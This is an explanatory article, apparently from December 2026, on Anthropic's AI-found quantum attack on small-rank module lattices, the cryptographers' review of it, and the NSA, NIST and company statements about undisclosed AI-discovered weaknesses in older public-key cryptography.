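CIRG wrote in its assessment that Anthropic had shared its findings with "several of us" on 16 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a short summary that relies on one other outlet, describes the closed MIT meeting in November as a meeting of CIRG. If that is right, the group had been working for about two weeks before the public heard of it.

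This history raised the question of whether the group was independent. Kanchwala asserted its independence in the headline *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. The members depended on Anthropic for early access to the papers. But they published their assessment the day the papers came out, so any cryptographer who distrusted them could check their conclusions against the originals.

The other clue that weekend was a hash of the main paper's title, which Charles Hoskinson had posted. Changing a single letter of a text gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash, so Hoskinson could not have posted the hash first and chosen a title to fit it later. But a hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess. If a title has ten places where the wording could vary, with four plausible choices at each, there are about a million candidates (4^10), and a laptop can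 hash them all in seconds. An accidental match is so unlikely that Michael DeBono could be sure of the title as soon as one of the AI-generated candidates matched the hash. If Hoskinson had added 32 random characters to the title before hashing it, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there would have been 2^128 times as many candidates. He could have revealed the characters along with the title afterwards.

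The hash did not show how Hoskinson had learned the title. Aaronson first described him as one of the many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, but called him "a cryptocurrency executive" in a later version of the post, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Hoskinson may have heard the title from somebody else.

Aaronson published his 30 November post at 12:17 p.m. Austin time, when only the paper's title was public. Reuters had already reported that an announcement was coming. After the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

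### What Anthropic published

The main paper has a long title that begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices*. The rest of the title adds module lattices "of Small Rank", built over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Module lattices are the structured kind, and the rank is the number of blocks along a side. A power-of-two cyclotomic ring is the arithmetic that produces the pattern inside each block. In a block of size four, for example, the row a, b, c, d is followed by −d, a, b, c. Block sizes must be powers of two, and Ryan gives the sizes in NIST's lattice systems as 256, 512 and 1,024.

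Until now, the most practical attacks on these systems have mostly ignored the pattern and treated a structured lattice as a generic one of the same size. Cryptographers set key sizes on the assumption that an attacker can do no better. Anthropic proved that a quantum computer can do better when the blocks are extremely large. CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the block size, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. This is quasi-polynomial in n when the rank is fixed.

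The other three papers instead strengthen the theoretical case for *unstructured* lattices. Anthropic also reported that it searched for, but did not find, a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system or a better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices can withstand quantum computers. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models searched, and CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into each.

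Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* reports that Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with finding the method. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company was testing what its unreleased models could do, and that it sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November. The HAWK attack in July had come from a similar exercise.

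Anthropic released the papers with proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the reasoning. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that a correct formal proof need not match every claim in the accompanying paper, and links to Anthropic's list of where the two differ. The Lean proofs also cannot show whether the algorithm matters for security, because that depends on how many operations it needs at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that number separately. Its members used AI models to reduce it as far as they could and made assumptions that favoured the attacker, but still arrived at a "galactic" number of operations.

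In a footnote, CIRG mentions another recent line of attack on structured lattices, which it says is separate from Anthropic's result. This attack runs on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time and uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It could also have started the RingLWE rumour of 20 November, but Anthropic's result is the more likely source because Anthropic had shown it to outsiders only four days before the rumour appeared.

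### How much of lattice cryptography the result affects

Assuming the result was correct, Aaronson initially wrote that RingLWE and ModuleLWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He concluded that some of the main codes people had adopted on NIST's advice were not really post-quantum. He expected the field to fall back on generic lattice problems, which were "apparently still standing" but need larger keys.

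Aaronson was right about generic lattices, as Anthropic's other papers and its failed searches confirm, but his statement about structured lattices was too broad. CIRG wrote that the algorithm applies to "some versions" of RingLWE and ModuleLWE, and the words "of Small Rank" in the paper's title are a real restriction. After reading the paper, Aaronson updated his post to say that the most important new information was that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He wrote that the effect on encryption might therefore depend "**strongly**" on whether anyone can improve that part of the running time.

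A lattice problem with 1,024 unknowns shows why the rank matters so much. A designer can split such a problem into a few large blocks or many small ones. CIRG's formula does not specify poly(k), so the table uses two invented polynomials, k^2 and then k, with base-2 logarithms and no other constants.

| Size of block, n | Rank, k | Steps if poly(k) is k^2 | Steps if poly(k) is k |
|---|---|---|---|
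| 1,024 | 1 | 2^100 | 2^100 |
| 256 | 4 | 2^1,024 | 2^256 |
| 64 | 16 | 2^9,216 | 2^576 |
| 16 | 64 | 2^65,536 | 2^1,024 |

With a single large block, the cost is the quasi-polynomial 2^100. As the blocks shrink, the lattice becomes more like a generic one and the algorithm soon loses its advantage. The strongest version of ML-KEM has the shape in the row with blocks of 256. In that row, replacing k^2 with k removes three quarters of the exponent, which is the kind of improvement Aaronson had in mind. (The real algorithm is far more expensive than these figures suggest, as CIRG's estimate shows.)

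The rank also explains why CIRG advised organisations to use the highest security level that each application can support. The higher levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA have more blocks, so going by the published running time, each step up makes Anthropic's attack harder, as it does older attacks.

Even after the update, Aaronson and the cryptographers who wrote about the standards differed in emphasis. Ryan thought that ML-KEM, ML-DSA and a related signature system called FN-DSA "still have solid foundations", but that cryptographers should reassess their strength. Otto quoted Anthropic as calling ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", although it was less confident in them over the long run. These assessments do not fit well with the description "not really post-quantum at all".

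Part of the difference comes from the word "hard". To a complexity theorist, the fall to quasi-polynomial growth in running time is enormous, although the problem is still not easy by the usual standard, which requires a polynomial algorithm. For an engineer with keys to protect, nothing had changed on 30 November, because the older attacks still needed the least computation.

Aaronson's stronger point was his worry since 2022 that the extra structure would one day enable an attack. Anthropic's algorithm exploits that structure. CIRG did not tell anyone to abandon the standards, but it urged NIST and other bodies to standardise more systems based on diverse designs "even at some cost in efficiency", which is close to what Aaronson had been asking for.

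### Why there was no imminent danger

Aaronson gave three reasons why the result did not threaten encryption in use: the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and people apparently do not use the new lattice systems on their own.

Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the attack, so it is not possible today. Secrets that must last are still at risk, because an eavesdropper can keep recorded traffic until both the machine and a much better version of the algorithm exist. Signatures are safer in this respect, because a forger generally needs a working attack while people still trust the key. Ryan reports that ML-KEM is used much more widely than the lattice signature systems because organisations hurried to protect their traffic against later decryption.

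The number of operations is the most convincing of the three points. NIST meant the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break as a 128-bit secret key, which takes up to 2^128 guesses. Anthropic's attack takes far more than 2^1000 operations, which makes it much slower than the attacks it was supposed to improve on, and those are already far too slow to be practical.

Aaronson pointed out that constants often improve, and CIRG thought it "reasonable to expect" a better version of the attack in the near future. But reducing 2^1000 operations to 2^100 requires a speed-up by a factor of 2^900, which is about 90 successive thousandfold speed-ups. Only a change to the exponent, such as a weaker dependence on the rank, could realistically close the gap.

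Anthropic said it had tested whether the method could become a real-world threat and concluded that it could not. CIRG left the question open. That caution seems justified, since one company's failure to improve a new algorithm in a short time is only modest evidence that nobody ever will.

Aaronson's remaining reason, that these systems "apparently aren't used in isolation", refers to *hybrid* encryption. Two devices agree on one secret using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then combine them into the key that protects their messages. An attacker who recovers only one secret cannot read the messages. This is a sensible precaution against a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer could exploit.

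A hybrid of lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography offers almost no protection against Anthropic's algorithm, however. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the lattice attack could break the elliptic-curve half with Shor's algorithm, using a tiny fraction of the computing resources. CIRG also recommended hybrids, but asked for schemes "based on different mathematical foundations". Combining a lattice system with a post-quantum system of another kind would leave a quantum attacker with two hard problems to solve.

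Ryan advised people who run these systems to do nothing for now. He thought they were more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change of keys or software than by leaving ML-KEM in place. He also told them to prepare, over the longer term, for a change of key size or algorithm in case standards bodies ask for one. CIRG likewise wanted designers to build systems in which they can quickly replace a single scheme.

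### The response of NIST

NIST had not commented on the result when Ryan published his answers on 1 December. He expected it to take "weeks or months" to work out what the result meant for the standards. That pace is reasonable because a hasty warning about ML-KEM could have delayed the move away from RSA and elliptic curves.

NIST was also preparing a backup to ML-KEM before the papers appeared. It had chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. HQC is a system for agreeing on keys, so it cannot replace ML-DSA for signatures. The hash-based standard SLH-DSA is an alternative for that purpose, but its signatures are much longer.

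US agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in a statement on 2 December. They are unlikely to have recommended the new standards so strongly if they thought Anthropic had broken them. But the statement was about other discoveries, so it did not assess the lattice papers.

### Why Anthropic did not publish sooner

Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had not "just" released the paper once the rumours started. The question is fair given the known dates, since the company had drafts ready for outsiders on 16 November and published 14 days later.

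Justin Drake, the Ethereum Foundation researcher who had warned wallet owners in October, said that Anthropic postponed the papers twice. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports his account and adds that a review group was evaluating attacks on NIST's standards in the meantime. If Drake is right, Anthropic meant to publish the papers earlier and delayed them as speculation rose, though its reasons are less clear.

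The review is the most obvious explanation for the delay. A paper announcing a quantum algorithm for module lattices, with no independent estimate of the computing resources it would need, would probably have produced headlines that AI had broken the new encryption standards. By waiting, Anthropic could publish on the same day as 21 cryptographers who called the attack "galactic" and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum systems. Reporters used that assessment straight away, and Otto built much of an article on it that evening.

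The wait protected nobody, though, because there was no attack to carry out. Anthropic could also have published a short notice saying that a theoretical result on lattices was under review and that RSA was not involved. That would have stopped the lattice paper from causing rumours about RSA.

Anthropic may have had a reason to avoid even a notice about its lattice results. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. Anthropic called the weaknesses "unrelated" to its lattice papers. If it already knew about them in late November, people might have responded to a notice about lattices by asking what else it had found, and it could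 not have answered freely. This is a guess, since the joint statement does not give it as the reason for the delay.

### Aaronson's statements and the published result

By 5 December readers could compare most of what Aaronson had written with something published.

| Date | What Aaronson wrote | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November | The AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" | Correct for at least one. Anthropic had shown the lattice result to outsiders nine days earlier. |
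| 25 November | He was much less sure what the bombshells were | He named no problem, so there is nothing to check. |
| 25 November | Some future algorithms would break systems now in use | The lattice algorithm does not. The forecast had no date and is still open. |
| 27 November | The labs would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis | Correct within three days, though Anthropic alone released it. |
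| 27 November | The result would not lead to imminent danger | CIRG, Ryan and Anthropic all agree. |
| 30 November | RingLWE and ModuleLWE were no longer hard for quantum computers | Too broad. The speed-up depends on large blocks and a small rank, as his own update made clear. |
| 30 November | Generic lattice problems were apparently still standing | Correct. Anthropic's other papers strengthen the case for them. |
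| 30 November | He had "no specific information" about any imminent danger to current encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed other weaknesses, which they say are no immediate threat to the public. |

Aaronson's 27 November statement fits the lattice result in every important respect. His 25 November claim is harder to match to a single event. If he had heard only about the lattice paper, "one or more" would be accurate but the plural "labs" would not, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI had the same algorithm.

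The joint statement supplies the missing evidence that both companies were holding unpublished findings about cryptography. It also makes the rumours that Aaronson declined to dismiss look more credible than they did on the evening of 30 November, when the lattice papers seemed to explain them fully. But he never claimed to know about these other weaknesses, so he deserves credit for keeping the question open, not for making a prediction.

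Nobody outside the companies and the government can yet tell whether the other weaknesses were among the bombshells of 25 November. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they found these weaknesses "in recent months", so they probably had at least some of them by then, but they have declined to publish exact dates.

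## The US government and company statements of 2 and 3 December

On Wednesday 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government issued two documents for different audiences, revealing that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting codes in use.

One was a press release from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reprints the full text. The agency wrote that "frontier SI companies" had told the government about "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some codes now in use. (ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) explains that SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The NSA called this "a significant threat" alongside quantum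 computing.

The other was a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies similarly said that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*), but added that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

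Neither document named a company, a system or a discovery. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

The agencies' reassurance ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. That wording does not exclude an attack that a rich government could use today against a few targets, or one that could endanger everybody in ten years. The agencies hinted at what worried them by pointing out, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), that the latest American models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. They were also bringing AI developers together with companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare, to prepare for criminals having the same abilities.

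### The NSA's instructions

The NSA wrote its guidance for the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which include the government's classified and military networks. The guidance is only advice for banks, websites and everyone else.

Operators are to list every public-key algorithm they use, work out which ones put them at most risk, and replace those first. The replacements come from the agency's approved list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which includes the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency also told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. Systems that cannot change yet may temporarily use older algorithms with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

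The NSA was especially concerned about equipment that checks its own *firmware*, the basic software built into a device. Such equipment accepts an update only if the signature on it is valid. Manufacturers may build the signature system into the hardware, so anyone who buys a device with an old system may later have to replace the whole device. The agency therefore wants buyers to specify CNSA 2.0 in new contracts and to leave enough memory and processing power to change algorithms later. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) considered this ability to change algorithms a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

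| Deadline | What must change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for National Security Systems |
| 2030 | Key agreement in the government's most important systems |
| 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | Remaining federal systems |

EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) gives the first date. The others come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The NSA (2026) had also announced post-quantum measures on 1 October, citing quantum computers as the reason. The policy was therefore in place before December. In December, the urgency increased and AI was added as a reason for it.

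### Why the agencies still recommended lattices

It seems odd to recommend lattice codes two days after Anthropic announced an attack on structured lattices, and the security expert Bruce Schneier was also surprised. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he argued that the new codes ought to be more vulnerable to AI because they have been studied less than the old ones. He concluded that the NSA must be worried about something in the older systems.

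On the evening of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had predicted that an assessment would take weeks or months. NIST also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new standards and promised an earlier timetable for withdrawing the old algorithms.

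The two risks also differ greatly in size. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin joked that the lattice attack needs a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". A far smaller one could break RSA and elliptic curves, and the government had now added AI discoveries to the threats against older systems. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* that industry experts drew the same conclusion from the lattice papers alone.

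Schneier's worry about untested codes is still reasonable in the long run. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), an Associated Press report, that AI may find more weaknesses in future encryption, or better ways to protect it. That is a good reason to make the new algorithms easy to replace, but not to keep using codes with known problems.

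### The eight companies

Late on 2 December, a few hours after the agencies, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement, though most people read about it the next day. In two sentences, the companies said that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and are helping others to follow it. They did not mention any discovery.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was less restrained. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote on X, adding that he could not give all the details yet. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that he named RSA and elliptic curves when pressed on which systems to worry about.

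Prince's posts were the clearest sign that week that the secret involved more than the lattice papers. The papers had been public for two days, so he would have had no reason to withhold their details. The posts are weaker evidence about RSA. Someone who must keep a secret may name a broad category to avoid revealing the exact system, and quantum computers are reason enough to replace both systems.

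Anthropic had acknowledged sharing its lattice research with the government before publishing it. On 2 December it did not say whether it was one of the companies behind the new warning.

### Looking for clues in the guidance

With no official answer, cryptographers studied the NSA's examples of unapproved algorithms, which included "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521". The numbers are the curves' sizes in bits. The description covers P-256, which much of the internet uses, and the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures.

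Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, took this as a hint that "we lost 256-bit ECC [elliptic-curve cryptography] specifically". Bellovin also suspected that an AI system had found an algorithm just good enough to threaten some curves. Since the NSA still accepted large RSA keys, he inferred that AI had made no progress on factoring.

| System | What the NSA's guidance tells operators | What outsiders inferred |
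|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Find them; they are not approved | Valsorda, Bellovin and Schneier: probably weaker than people thought |
| P-384 and P-521 | Approved on an older list | Bellovin: still acceptable |
| RSA, 3,072 bits or more | May serve as a stopgap | Bellovin: no advance in factoring |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Adopt them | Not the source of the warning |

The inference about curves is plausible but not certain. As Matishak and Martin pointed out, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken the unapproved algorithms, and it had not approved them for these systems in the first place. A routine reminder might have contained the same examples. But it would probably also have mentioned 2,048-bit RSA, which is very common and smaller than the agency allows. RSA relies on factoring, while the NSA's examples all rely on some form of the discrete logarithm problem.

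Schneier later added that he had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 "was broken". This left readers in much the same position as Aaronson's bombshells had, except that Schneier named the system. His source may have had inside knowledge or read Valsorda's analysis, which was already circulating. Schneier noted that the news matched "the collective hunches of the cryptographers", but the match is extra evidence only if his source had not heard those hunches.

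He also warned that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can read a single message. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve using an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. If, for illustration, a new attack removed a quarter of the exponent and took 2^96 steps, a supercomputer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 2,500 years per key instead of 11 trillion. Cryptographers would call the curve broken even though nobody's bank account would be in danger. A 384-bit curve would go from 2^192 steps to 2^144, so it would still be harder to attack than the 256-bit curve was before the new attack.

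The NSA would have to take even that attack seriously. If computers doubled in speed every three years, its running time would fall from 2,500 years to about 15 months after 33 years. Bellovin doesn't much mind if somebody can read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years, but he noted that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for at least that long, and an adversary may already be storing the encrypted messages.

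### Experts' complaints about the warnings

Geller reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories, which he considered a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

The confusion was understandable because, in one day, the NSA warned of "a significant threat" and signed a statement playing down the danger, while an executive who had been briefed called the matter "a big deal". These statements are consistent if the discovery weakened some codes without making them breakable yet, but readers had to infer that.

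In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) was more critical of the secrecy. He pointed out that NIST had named no algorithms and seemed to have addressed only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures. As he understood it, the cryptographers who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. He feared a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, when companies spent years fixing how computers stored dates before the year 2000. Hasty changes can take down important systems, and a company that does not know which algorithm is weak cannot replace it first.

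He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and used them for spying. If so, earlier disclosure could have allowed a slower and cheaper upgrade. He had no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could know. But because the NSA both breaks and protects codes, people will ask this whenever it issues a warning it won't explain.

### What the companies confirmed on 5 December

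On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the government's announcement had referred to weaknesses their researchers found. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the *Financial Times* had reported the companies' role two days earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics", which rules out a faulty chip or a programming mistake. They also said NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic curves, so the problem must lie among the older systems. The companies did not say which systems are affected or whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

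Both companies are bringing forward the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. This is better evidence of concern than a public warning because it requires money and engineering time. The timing also suggests that they do not expect an attack within weeks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, also thought the statement strongly suggested that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

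The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used codes. Schneier cited a report in The Information that OpenAI has told its researchers to avoid mathematics that could break cryptography. He thought this would help for only a few months, until open models caught up.

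The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two of them had separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third could plausibly do the same. Secrecy gives defenders an unknown amount of time, which may run out before most organisations finish upgrading.

The White House promoted the companies' statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued his own, calling for the companies and the government to cooperate. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "people don't need to hoard food" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

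Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. His remark is not fully independent confirmation, because the centre had learned of the discovery from an NSA briefing and he did not say whether its own experts had checked the mathematics.

### More than one discovery, and more than one lab

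The official wording on 2 December already suggested that more was involved than Anthropic's lattice paper. The NSA referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and described the new threat as existing "alongside" quantum computing, whereas the lattice attack needs a quantum computer. But the wording was not conclusive, because software already uses ML-KEM and a loosely written sentence about systems "currently in use" could have included it. Matishak and Martin also reported that the connection to Anthropic's research was unclear.

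The 5 December statement settled two of the three questions. More than one lab was involved, and the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The number of separate weaknesses is still uncertain. The companies used the plural, while Constantin quotes Whitehouse referring to "a discovery". Both labs may have found the same weakness, just as both had proved that VP and VNP differ.

The newly disclosed weaknesses affect systems in use, but the companies and governments that know the details say the risk is not immediate. The confirmed findings therefore differ from both the theoretical result Aaronson knew about on 27 November and the rumours of immediate danger. He was right not to dismiss the rumours, although the official statements do not confirm any particular one.

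The statements make some of the rumours less likely. A practical proof of P = NP should also threaten the post-quantum standards, but the companies say their findings do not. A fast factoring method would be hard to reconcile with the NSA's acceptance of 3,072-bit RSA, even as a stopgap.

The earliest rumour, from 15 November and about ECDSA, now looks the most credible. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, the rumour was correct about the family of codes 17 days before the government's warning. It could still have been a lucky guess, because ECDSA protects Bitcoin and is an obvious subject for a rumour among cryptocurrency investors.
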